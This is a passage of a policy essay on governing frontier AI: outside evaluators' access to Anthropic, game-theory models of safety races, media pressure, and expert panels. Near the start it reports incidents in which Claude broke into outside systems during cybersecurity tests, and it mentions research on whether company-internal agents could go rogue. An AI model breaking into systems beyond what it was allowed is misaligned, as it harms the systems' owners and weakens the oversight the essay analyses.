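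Greater access led to a sharper disagreement. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

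A reader of the public version would reasonably have thought that Anthropic was further from a doubling than its staff believed. An evaluator with access to the private version could correct that impression, at least roughly.

Preparing for scrutiny can also reveal problems that a company has missed. In July 2026, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth, from January, after they assembled transcripts for METR in August and noticed some that the search had overlooked. They then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. Staff found the fourth incident before METR had examined anything, which suggests that even a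 modest prospect of being checked makes a company search more carefully.

METR may still be unable to stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous. In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor, and the supervisor can order the bank to change its conduct.

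The social ties seem to matter less than Gyges supposes, since METR has criticised Anthropic repeatedly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. But a company that dislikes such criticism can offer less access next time. This gives an evaluator some reason to be gentle, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it had been.

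### When promises become expensive

The most common objection to engagement is that developers will keep their promises only until competition makes them costly. Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that fails a safety test, and breaking the promise would cost it $200 million in lost customers and staff. If it has a comfortable lead over its rivals, a delay might cost $50 million, so it keeps its word. If a rival is a few weeks behind and the delay would cost $1 billion, the developer has a strong reason to release the model, even though the public most needs the promise kept in a close race.

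OpenAI was unusually frank about this pressure in its clause about rivals. Google's decision on weapons and the changes to Anthropic's framework fit the same pattern. But these three cases were chosen because the promises weakened, so they cannot show how often companies keep their promises. Companies also keep some commitments even when doing so hurts their business, and those get less attention.

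However, a government can make a company's promise enforceable once it has been given, an arrangement examined formally in some game models of an AI race. Consumer-protection law already does this to a degree. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy, and the company accepted a settlement that forbade further deception but required no payment. In 2019 the commission found that Facebook had violated the settlement and imposed a $5 billion penalty, large enough to change the calculation in the example above. The process took eight years, and some researchers expect AI to surpass human experts in less time than that.

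Deception law punishes false statements, so it also doesn't cover a developer that announces a weaker framework before acting on it. A purchasing contract could close this gap by fixing the developer's promise for several years, or a statute could require notice and a regulator's consent before a developer weakens its framework. Either would turn a voluntary promise into something close to a binding rule, though the company would have chosen the terms.

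Companies can respond by choosing terms they can easily meet. Calvin's complaints include a second, weaker document that Anthropic wrote to supplement its main framework. This document contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends it too on grounds of flexibility, and a lawyer would probably have advised the same.

### Developers who never join and people who mean harm

Engagement works only on those who choose to take part. The six signatories of the September accord were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside companies could go rogue, but xAI did not. A developer with poor safety practices has the most to lose from an inspection and can decline it,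 yet one such developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

National borders limit engagement less than they limit enforcement. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, although no Western regulator could have forced it to. A shared standard may spread because foreign customers ask for it or because engineers in different countries find it useful, and governments can pay other states to adopt one. A secret military project would probably stay outside any such arrangement because it has no customers to reassure.

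Malicious users are even harder to influence. A terrorist has no reputation to protect, and a criminal who finds a way around a model's safeguards may earn more by selling it than by claiming a reward. Engagement can affect these people only through developers, by encouraging them to build better filters, monitor accounts more closely and protect the model's weights more securely. Filters and monitoring stop working once someone steals the weights or a developer publishes them.

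## Punishment and reward in models of an AI race

A developer that keeps its safety promises while it has a clear lead may break them when a rival is close behind. Punishment or reward could change that decision, but there have been too few AI races to compare the two directly. The Anh Han of Teesside University and co-authors have compared them using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. In their models, the better choice depends mainly on how dangerous careless work is and how much an incentive costs to provide.

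### A race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race in which two developers each need W steps of progress to win a prize, B. In every round, each developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves a developer forward one step. Unsafe work costs nothing extra and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers also split a small benefit, b, in each round from products they sell. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and they share it if they tie.

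A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned. The probability is p/2 for a developer that works unsafely half the time and zero for one that always works safely.

In the main examples the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 steps, s is 1.5, b is 4 and c is 1. The prize is then worth 100 per step, so b and c hardly matter. Han and colleagues measure earnings per round, which makes speed valuable in itself. An unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds instead of 100, so it earns the prize at 1.5 times the rate. If V stands for B/W, the prize per step, a developer's average earnings are roughly:

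| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Work safely | V/2 | 0 |
| Work unsafely | (1 − p) × sV | (1 − p) × sV/2 |

Two safe developers each earn V/2, and two unsafe ones each earn (1 − p) × sV/2. The pair therefore earns more by being safe when p > 1 − 1/s.

Developers may not choose what is better for the pair. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns more. Over the long run, this population favours the strategy that does better against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Adding up each row of the table shows that safety does better if V/2 > (1 − p) × (sV + sV/2), which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3s).

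When s is 1.5, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78, and they divide races into three regions:

| Probability of disaster | Better for the pair | What developers do unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Speed | Work unsafely |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safety | Work unsafely |
| Above 0.78 | Safety | Work safely |

Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in the middle region, because only that region is a dilemma. The dilemma changes within the region at p = 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. Below that point, such as at p = 0.5, a developer does better by working unsafely whatever its rival does. Above it, safety is the best reply to a safe rival. At p = 0.7, for example, unsafe work would earn only 0.45V instead of 0.5V. Developers still end up working unsafely because a safe developer gets nothing if its rival is unsafe. Above the threshold, credible proof that the rival is being careful could therefore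 be enough without any penalty.

In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move. This fails here because an unsafe developer gains a lead in the first round, before a safe one can retaliate, and keeps it to the end.

These boundaries apply to short races in which the prize outweighs everything else. If the race takes a million steps, the prize averages 0.01 per step, far less than b, and most developers work safely because safety protects their regular income. Some are more cautious than is best for the group. In long races the chance of exposure matters more than speed, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring sometimes improves the result.

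### Incentives that change a developer's speed

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a 2021 follow-up by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models a race in which developers can punish and reward each other. A punisher works safely and slows a rival that worked unsafely in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. A rewarder also works safely and speeds up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

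Suppose punishment slows both the punisher and its target by 1 step per round. The punisher stops completely, and the unsafe developer slows from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. The unsafe developer still wins, but it needs about 198 rounds instead of 67, which cuts its earnings per round by two thirds. Punishers can then compete with unsafe developers whenever p is above about 0.60, whereas ordinary safe developers need p to be above 0.78.

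Rewards are almost useless when giving one slows the rewarder as much as it speeds up the recipient. When two rewarders meet, each gains one step per round from the other's help and loses one by helping, so they move no faster than before.

In the dilemma region, when p is 0.75, a population with neither punishers nor rewarders spends about 95 percent of the time with everyone working unsafely, according to the model's formulas.

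| Cost to the giver | Effect on the rival | Pressure to copy high earners | Unsafe play with punishers | Unsafe play with rewarders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Weak | 34% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 3 | Weak | 26% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 3 | Stronger | 72% | 0% |

Punishers don't eliminate unsafe play because, when everyone is safe, they earn the same as ordinary safe developers. Their numbers can therefore fall by chance, and unsafe developers can then take over again.

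Rewards do better in the lower two rows because the effect is larger than the cost. Two rewarders each move at 1 + 3 − 1.5, or 2.5 steps per round, so each earns 2.5V/2 instead of V/2. Putting this into the earlier comparison gives

p > 1 − (1 + effect − cost)/(3s)

which moves the upper boundary from 0.78 to 0.44. Rewarders themselves almost vanish in the long run, since ordinary safe developers accept their help and give none back. But they first displace the unsafe developers, and the population then spends most of its time being safe.

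In the last row, the same punishment works much worse when developers are more inclined to copy high earners. A punishment this strong halts both projects, so a few punishers among many unsafe developers earn nothing and attract no imitators. Punishers out-earn unsafe developers only when they make up more than a quarter of the population. Rewarders need less than a fifth, because they earn so much when they meet each other. The stronger the pressure to copy high earners, the harder it is for a small group to reach the share it needs.

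These successes require an extremely generous reward. Help from a rival raises a safe developer's speed from 1 to 4, before subtracting the speed it loses by helping in return, and safe work becomes faster than unsafe work without becoming any more dangerous. Sharing a safety technique might help the recipient more than it hurts the giver, but it is hard to think of anything a real developer could share that would speed up safe work this much. Large subsidies might come closer, though they would come from a government rather than a rival. The first row is a better guide to modest incentives, and punishment clearly does better there.

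### When punishment goes too far

Punishment can do harm in the low-risk region, where both developers would be better off working fast. Suppose it slows the punisher by 0.3 and the unsafe rival by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Others copy the punisher, and safe development spreads even though developers would earn more if they all worked fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. At p = 0.25, two unsafe developers would each earn about 56 per round, compared with 50 for two safe ones, so the loss is about 11 percent.

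Rewards don't cause this problem in their simulations. In the low-risk region, ordinary safe developers displace the rewarders, and unsafe developers then displace the safe ones. Han and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to prefer rewards when they don't know how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when they know early that the danger is high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

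The model's results give this advice only limited support. When the cost and effect were both 1, punishment caused no over-regulation at p = 0.25, where the population worked unsafely all the time, and it greatly reduced unsafe play at p = 0.75. Rewards of that size had no advantage anywhere. The advice makes sense only if punishment has a low enough cost and a large enough effect to let the punisher overtake.

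Wrongly allowing unsafe work also does more harm than wrongly forcing safety. Forcing safety when the risk is low (p = 0.25) loses each developer about 6 per round. Allowing unsafe work when the risk is high (p = 0.75) loses each about 31, because two unsafe developers earn 19 each and two safe ones earn 50 each. A regulator choosing between a sanction that always works and a reward that never does should therefore choose the sanction, unless it thinks the low-risk case is about five times as likely as the high-risk one.

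### Letting developers decline

A regulator could avoid over-regulation if it knew which region a race was in, but it rarely will. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) proposes a way to avoid over-regulation without that knowledge. Before the race, each developer decides whether to commit to working safely, and an agreement takes effect only if both commit. If a developer commits and then cheats, its rival or an institution such as the European Union punishes it. A developer that openly declines to commit may work as it likes.

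With punishment by rivals, the simulated developers have five strategies:

- commit, keep the promise and punish cheats;
- commit and keep the promise, but leave punishment to others;
- commit and cheat;
- decline, and work safely anyway;
- decline, and work unsafely.

Developers that intend to keep a promise work unsafely if their rival refuses to make one, which makes declining much less attractive in the dilemma region. At p = 0.5, two committed developers each earn 50 per round, while two unsafe ones each earn about 38. A developer that declines earns about 38, because its rival also works unsafely, rather than the 75 it could earn against a trusting rival. Committing is the better choice as long as the commitment itself costs little.

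At p = 0.25, two unsafe developers earn 56 each, more than the 50 they would earn by committing, so they decline and nobody punishes them. At very high risk, developers work safely even without an agreement. The scheme therefore gives the better result for the pair in all three regions, and nobody has to measure the risk. In the simulations, unsafe decliners were the most common type at low risk, committed punishers in the lower part of the dilemma region, and safe decliners at higher risk.

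The threat to race against developers that decline to commit is not essential, since a variant in which safe developers always stayed safe produced similar levels of safety. Cheats do need to be punished, because some developers committed and then cheated when punishment was inefficient. Punishment by an institution gave similar results to punishment by rivals, although a weaker penalty worked less well in the dilemma region.

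This is a good argument for penalizing developers who break voluntary promises, which the White House commitments of 2023 did not do. It gives much less support to letting developers refuse to promise anything. Refusing is harmless in the model because developers refuse only when speed is better for both of them, but speed may not be better for anyone else.

### If the disaster harms other people

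In the basic model, a disaster wipes out only the unsafe developer's own earnings. Han and colleagues report in the 2019 paper that the boundaries of a short race stay the same if the racers share the loss. This offers limited reassurance, because a safe developer that has lost the race has little left to lose, so sharing the loss barely affects it. A real catastrophe could harm people far more than they stood to gain from the race.

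It is easy to add such a harm. Let H be the damage to everyone beyond the lost earnings, measured in prizes, and suppose the chance of disaster is p whether one developer works unsafely or both do. Two safe developers together earn V per round. Two unsafe ones earn (1 − p) × sV and cause average damage of p × H × sV. Safety is then better for society when

p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + H)

If the prize is worth $1 trillion and a disaster kills a million people, with each life valued at $10 million, H is 10 and the lower boundary falls from 0.33 to 0.03. If the disaster kills eight billion people, H is 80,000 and the boundary falls to about one in 240,000.

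Harm to outsiders doesn't move the upper boundary, because developers ignore such harm. The boundary falls only if the disaster also harms the developers. If each developer loses h prizes on top of its earnings, even when its rival caused the disaster, the upper boundary becomes (3 − 1/s)/(3 + 2h).

| Who loses in a disaster | Safety is better for society above | Developers work safely unaided above |
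|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe developers | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Outsiders too, by 10 prizes | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Each developer too, by one extra prize | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Outsiders and each developer | 0.03 | 0.47 |

Personal fear makes developers more careful, but much less careful than society would want. The dilemma region becomes much wider in the second row and stays about the same width in the fourth. The region where speed is better shrinks in every row after the first, so over-regulation becomes a much smaller worry. A sanction that forces safety at p = 0.25 is a mistake in the original model but correct in the other three cases.

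The same change makes the freedom to decline a serious flaw. If only outsiders stood to lose more, developers at p = 0.25 would still decline to commit, and the scheme would let them race. A government worried about catastrophe would have to make the commitment a binding rule, at least above some level of risk.

Other economists include the wider harm in their models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan also allows the losses from failure to exceed the racer's own investment, to explain why the United States and China are accelerating despite acknowledging that AGI might cause a global catastrophe. Both models give reason to doubt that developers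 will slow down just because the danger threatens them too.

### Winners, rivals and detection

The dilemma also depends on the winner taking everything. Suppose the two developers instead split the prize in proportion to their speeds, so that a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets 40 percent. The same comparison then puts the upper boundary at 0.33, the same as the lower one, so the dilemma disappears. Real AI markets probably lie between these cases. Several companies sell competing models today, but the first to build a superintelligence might gain a permanent lead.

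A policy that reduces the winner's advantage could therefore work as well as a penalty. Han and colleagues mention the Windfall Clause, a proposal for companies to promise to share a large part of any enormous profits with society. This would make winning less valuable to companies, but not to a government that wants superintelligence for military power.

When the risk is below 0.33, speed is better for the pair only because an earlier prize counts for more. If developers cared about the total prize and not about when it arrived, two unsafe developers would gain nothing from both hurrying. Safety would then be better for the pair at any risk above zero, but developers would choose it on their own only above 0.67. Speed is therefore better at low risk only to the extent that people benefit from getting advanced AI sooner.

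More rivals make the dilemma worse. With five developers, one unsafe competitor can take the prize from four safe ones, and the upper boundary rises to about 0.94. Han and colleagues find that the region where safety prevails unaided disappears as the number of developers grows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. They conclude that consolidation can help in some circumstances, as can limits on resources, commitment devices and cautious entry by a public developer. Consolidation would also concentrate power.

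Punishment, like a fine on a single firm, also achieves little if the regulator rarely finds the breach. In these models, a punisher always sees what its rival did and responds in the next round. Suppose instead that an institution catches a cheating developer with probability d and slows it enough that it loses the race. At p = 0.5, a developer that cheats a committed rival earns 75 per round if nobody notices, compared with 50 for keeping its promise. Cheating is then the worse choice when d is above one third. At p = 0.35, near the bottom of the dilemma region, d must be almost one half to deter cheating.

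Punishment in the model slows a rival, which reasonably represents some real penalties, such as the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 or the denial of chips to Chinese developers. Unlike the model's punishers, a government isn't in the race and loses no speed by acting. But it may have aims of its own, and developers may lobby it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the influence of firms, users and regulators on one another as a subject for future research.

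### Pressure from users and the press

Customers can punish a careless developer without a regulator's help. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models users who can adopt every product, adopt none, follow free but random recommendations, or pay for investigative journalism that judges a developer correctly with probability q.

If every user follows the good journalists, a safe developer makes a sale with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. A developer earns more by being safe when the extra cost of safety is less than (2q − 1) times the value of a sale. If a sale is worth 0.4, that limit is 0.32 when the journalists are right 90 percent of the time and 0.08 when they are right 60 percent of the time.

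Once most products are safe, users tend to stop paying for journalism and adopt everything, so unsafe developers return and journalism becomes worth paying for again. In some conditions the market collapses, leaving only unsafe products that nobody is willing to use. In one version of the model, da Fonseca and colleagues found that 38.6 percent of the starting points they tried led to collapse. In one case, the market cycled when half of the developers were safe at the start and collapsed when 45 percent were. When simulations allowed random changes of strategy, the market could recover from a collapse.

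Press coverage changes some conduct. After a journalist exposed contract terms that stopped departing OpenAI staff from criticising the company, OpenAI removed them. But the model covers only harm to a product's users. Customers have less reason to avoid a product that is useful to them and dangerous to everyone else, and they can't boycott a system that a developer uses only internally. Media pressure is therefore a poor substitute for sanctions against catastrophic risk.

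### People and language models in the race

Real people don't follow the theory closely. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online volunteers play a version of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 people finished it. Safe work moved a player one step and unsafe work 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The winner received 100 points but could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

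At its main settings, the model predicts 99 percent unsafe play when the risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and only 2 percent when it is 90 percent. People took somewhat more risks at 10 percent than at the higher levels, but their behaviour did not differ significantly between 60 and 90 percent. A separate test of players' willingness to gamble did not predict how they would behave in the race. A model with much more random behaviour fits the results better, which suggests that the sharp boundaries should be read as rough tendencies.

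A player's choices depended much more on the rival. In one analysis, the odds of working unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe work more often when both had just played safely, but this result barely reached statistical significance, and it was not significant in an analysis that left out first-round choices. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either comparison before collecting the data, and cause and effect are hard to separate because earlier moves influence later ones.

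If the effect of a rival's behaviour is real, it is a reason to prefer policies that let developers see one another being careful over policies that only increase the danger to each. The experiment can't show whether punishment or reward works better, because players could use neither. It also involved small stakes and no harm to outsiders.

Language models are even less reliable stand-ins for developers. For *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. The rate for people was 56 percent. Individual people varied widely, whereas each model mostly repeated a few patterns.

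Some of these choices may not reflect strategy. Pham and colleagues gave a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 685 test questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The larger models may be much better at this, but they were still very sensitive to wording. For the models Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from very cautious to very bold raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, so a researcher could largely determine the result by rewriting one sentence.

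## What expert panels rank highest and lowest

Game models may show that a penalty would deter a careless developer, but they leave out most of politics, including whether a legislature would pass the penalty and whether an agency could find the staff to apply it. Researchers have asked panels of experts questions like these. The panels' rankings conflict, most sharply over independent audits.

### How a Delphi study turns opinions into a ranking

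Many such panels use the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. A typical study works like this:

1. The organisers write a list of options and a rating scale, often from 1 to 5.
2. Experts rate the options privately and explain their ratings.
3. The organisers show everyone the group's ratings and reasons, without names.
4. The experts revise their ratings if they wish, usually over one or two more rounds.
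5. The organisers combine the final ratings and put the options in order.

Anonymity makes it easier for panelists to disagree with a famous colleague, and their written reasons can clear up misunderstandings. But experts can converge on a wrong answer. In an early RAND experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest at first and only about twice the lowest by the end, but nobody could check whether the final estimates were any closer to the truth.

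The order also depends on how the organisers combine the ratings. Suppose five experts rate compulsory audits 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and a disclosure scheme 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. Audits have the higher median, 5 against 4, but the disclosure scheme has the higher mean, 3.6 against 3.4. The median favours a policy that most experts rate highly even if the rest strongly oppose it, whereas the mean gives that opposition more weight.

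Expert panels also define consensus differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) required at least 90 percent of ratings to fall within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to fall exactly on it. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) recorded high consensus when more than 80 percent of ratings fell on two neighbouring points. On one of its questions, 41 percent of the experts were neutral and 41 percent chose "unlikely", which counted as high consensus but would have fallen well short of the stricter test.

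When a study scores policies on several criteria, someone also has to weight them. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, made the weights explicit. (This is Julia Barnett of Northwestern University, not the MIRI author.) They scored sets of policies against harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation, with this formula:

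score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

Members of the public suggested the policies and rated their support for them, the research team estimated the costs, and a language model estimated how much each policy would reduce harm. The method selected only a few low-cost, popular policies when support, cost and harm reduction had equal weight, but many more when harm reduction had the most weight.

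The order of two policies can depend on how much weight public support and cost are given. Teaching digital literacy in schools scored 18.0 for public support and 3 for cost, while having social media companies give users more control over their newsfeeds scored 14.7 and 1.75. A government that cares mainly about public support would start with the schools, and one that is short of money would start with the newsfeeds. Most expert panels make a similar choice of weights, but few publish it as a formula.

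### RAND's panel preferred incentives to compulsion

The panel study most relevant to catastrophic risk is also from RAND. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to evaluate 11 categories of legal and policy measures. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the experts judged how desirable and feasible each category was as a way to encourage behaviour that makes an AI catastrophe less likely.

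The panel rated two categories as most promising: incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. It rated mandatory audits, government-imposed restrictions on actors, and mandatory safety standards as least promising. It therefore ranked engagement above coercion, but without enthusiasm, since it considered most categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. Romanosky and colleagues say that even the best options have limitations, which well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours for researchers could reduce.

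ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), an unsigned summary of the study, gives the panel's size as 16 experts, which may count only those who finished. In a panel that small, two people changing their minds would shift 12.5 percent of the votes, so small differences between categories would mean little.

The experts became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories as the rounds went on. They may have persuaded one another, as a Delphi study allows. But Donald Trump also returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Anyone rating the feasibility of federal regulation that month had a good reason to lower the score, whatever the other experts had written.

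The panel thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risk within five to ten years. After 22 months, Congress has passed none of the main frontier AI bills, so the forecast has held so far. But the forecast period has at least three years left, and Congress is considering much stronger bills than it was in early 2025.

Romanosky and colleagues suggested that progress might depend on states and voluntary action, and this has held up well. According to LawAI, state lawmakers introduced nearly twice as many AI bills in 2025 as in 2024. Six large companies also signed the White House accord in September 2026. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are compulsory, but they are closer to the disclosure the panel favoured than to the strict standards it doubted.

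The panel's low rating for restrictions on actors has held up less well. About 16 months later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, without a new statute. The forecast concerned comprehensive measures, so this does not refute it, but it does show that a restriction can be feasible for a president even when it has no chance of passing Congress. A single feasibility score can hide that difference.

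### Why audits came near the top of another survey

In December 2024, a few weeks before RAND's panel began, another group of researchers published a survey in which 76 specialists assessed 27 measures for reducing large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. The specialists' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

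The three measures that stood out were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits of models before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. More than 60 percent of the experts agreed with each one in all four risk areas that the survey covered, and more than 40 percent included each one in their preferred combination of measures. Third-party audits were therefore among the best options in one study and the worst in the other.

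Much of the conflict probably comes from the questions. The specialists judged whether a measure would work and whether it was technically feasible. RAND's experts judged whether a category of law or policy was desirable and feasible, and they evidently took politics into account, since they also doubted that the federal government would act. One person could hold a single set of opinions and give both answers, as these invented ratings show:

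| | Effect on risk | Technical feasibility | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits | 4.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Rewards for disclosing risks | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adding effect to technical feasibility gives 8.5 for audits and 7 for rewards. Adding effect to political feasibility gives 6 for audits and 7 for rewards. The ranking reverses even though the expert's ratings stay the same.

The studies also meant different things by "audits". RAND's category was mandatory audits, while the specialists assessed audits as a safety practice, which a developer could adopt under a law, a contract or a promise. An expert who thinks audits work well might still expect a legal mandate to lead to box-ticking, or to take effect before there are enough competent auditors. Since the studies, the companies that signed the September accord have voluntarily accepted an outside auditor, which suggests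 that compulsion was a large part of the problem.

Romanosky and colleagues report that RAND's experts also doubted that most categories were desirable. ThinkTankWeekly states instead that the experts considered nearly all the categories desirable and questioned only their feasibility, in which case the two studies would hardly disagree about the merits of audits. RAND's own account is safer to rely on. If it is right, the studies do disagree somewhat about those merits, and politics can't be the whole explanation.

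The choice of experts may partly explain the rankings. People who work for AI companies, campaign groups and regulators tend to disagree about compulsory measures, as an earlier consultation by the US telecommunications agency NTIA showed. The Center for American Progress told the agency that the industry's "sparse patchwork" of voluntary measures was not enough. OpenAI told it that voluntary commitments should suffice for some issues, including testing before deployment. An organiser could move audits up or down a ranking by inviting more people from one side.

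Experts in both studies rated disclosure highly. Incident reporting was one of the three best-rated measures in the specialists' survey, and incentives to disclose risks were one of the two best-rated categories in RAND's study. Because the two groups answered different questions, their agreement is stronger evidence for disclosure than either result alone, though it is still only evidence of what experts believe.

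### What European experts want and what they expect

Ojanen and colleagues asked experts about merit and politics separately to avoid mixing the two. Their mid-2024 study was a policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method designed to map disagreements instead of producing a consensus. They invited 203 experts from academia, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Of these, 29 took part, but only 12 answered both rounds. New experts could join for the second round, and nobody saw the full results of the first, so we can't tell from the answers whether discussion changed anyone's mind.

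The experts rated several statements about the future by how desirable and how likely the outcome was. The table shows the combined share who chose the two highest points on each scale, except that the 9 percent for restrictions on larger models is the share who chose "likely".

| Statement | Desirable | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models within a few years | 48% | 9% |
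| Robust global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 86% | 28% |
| AI will develop too fast for governments over the next ten years | 0% | 81% |
| EU rules will hinder innovation and drive companies and skilled workers elsewhere | 5% | 19% |

Almost half the panel wanted severe restrictions, but very few members expected them. A ranking that combined what members wanted with what they expected would put these restrictions near the bottom, and a reader might conclude that experts think they are a bad idea.

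Wording explains some of the gap. "Robust" implies that global governance will work, so almost anyone can approve of it, but that also makes it hard to expect within six years. The statement about restrictions covered both development and deployment and included open-source models, so an expert who wanted to restrict only some of these had no good way to answer.

The panel opposed voluntary measures much more strongly than RAND's panel did. Eighty percent disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice, and 10 percent agreed. One expert cited the United Kingdom, where developers had promised early access for testing but failed to provide it. Fifty-eight percent wanted the EU to regulate computing power and chips directly, though some thought this would be difficult in practice.

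Only one of the 19 people who answered the second round worked in industry, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. But the result also differs from RAND's partly because the EU had just adopted its AI Act, so binding rules were already law and the experts could concentrate on making them work. When asked what would keep the rules useful as AI changes, 67 percent rated enforcement resources very important, a higher share than for any other option. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, came last.

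### How large the experts think the risks are

The largest panel rated risks rather than policies. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed the three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each of 24 types of risk, experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

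The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks under two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, companies and governments add no new precautions. In the mitigation scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Five stayed above 10 percent even with mitigation: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

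| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These alarming figures use a broad definition of catastrophe, which covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. A very expensive computer failure that killed nobody could qualify. The organisers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some AI risks may already cause that much damage each year. In forecasting tournaments on the risk of 800 million deaths by 2030, estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent.

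The figures are also averages, so a few very worried experts can raise them a lot. If eight experts put a risk at 2 percent and two put it at 50 percent, the mean is 11.6 percent, even though most of the group considers the risk small. The panel did disagree sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are. Saeri and colleagues add that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

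Combining the 18 probabilities into one would be a mistake. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. But MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warn against this kind of calculation because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped a terrorist make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

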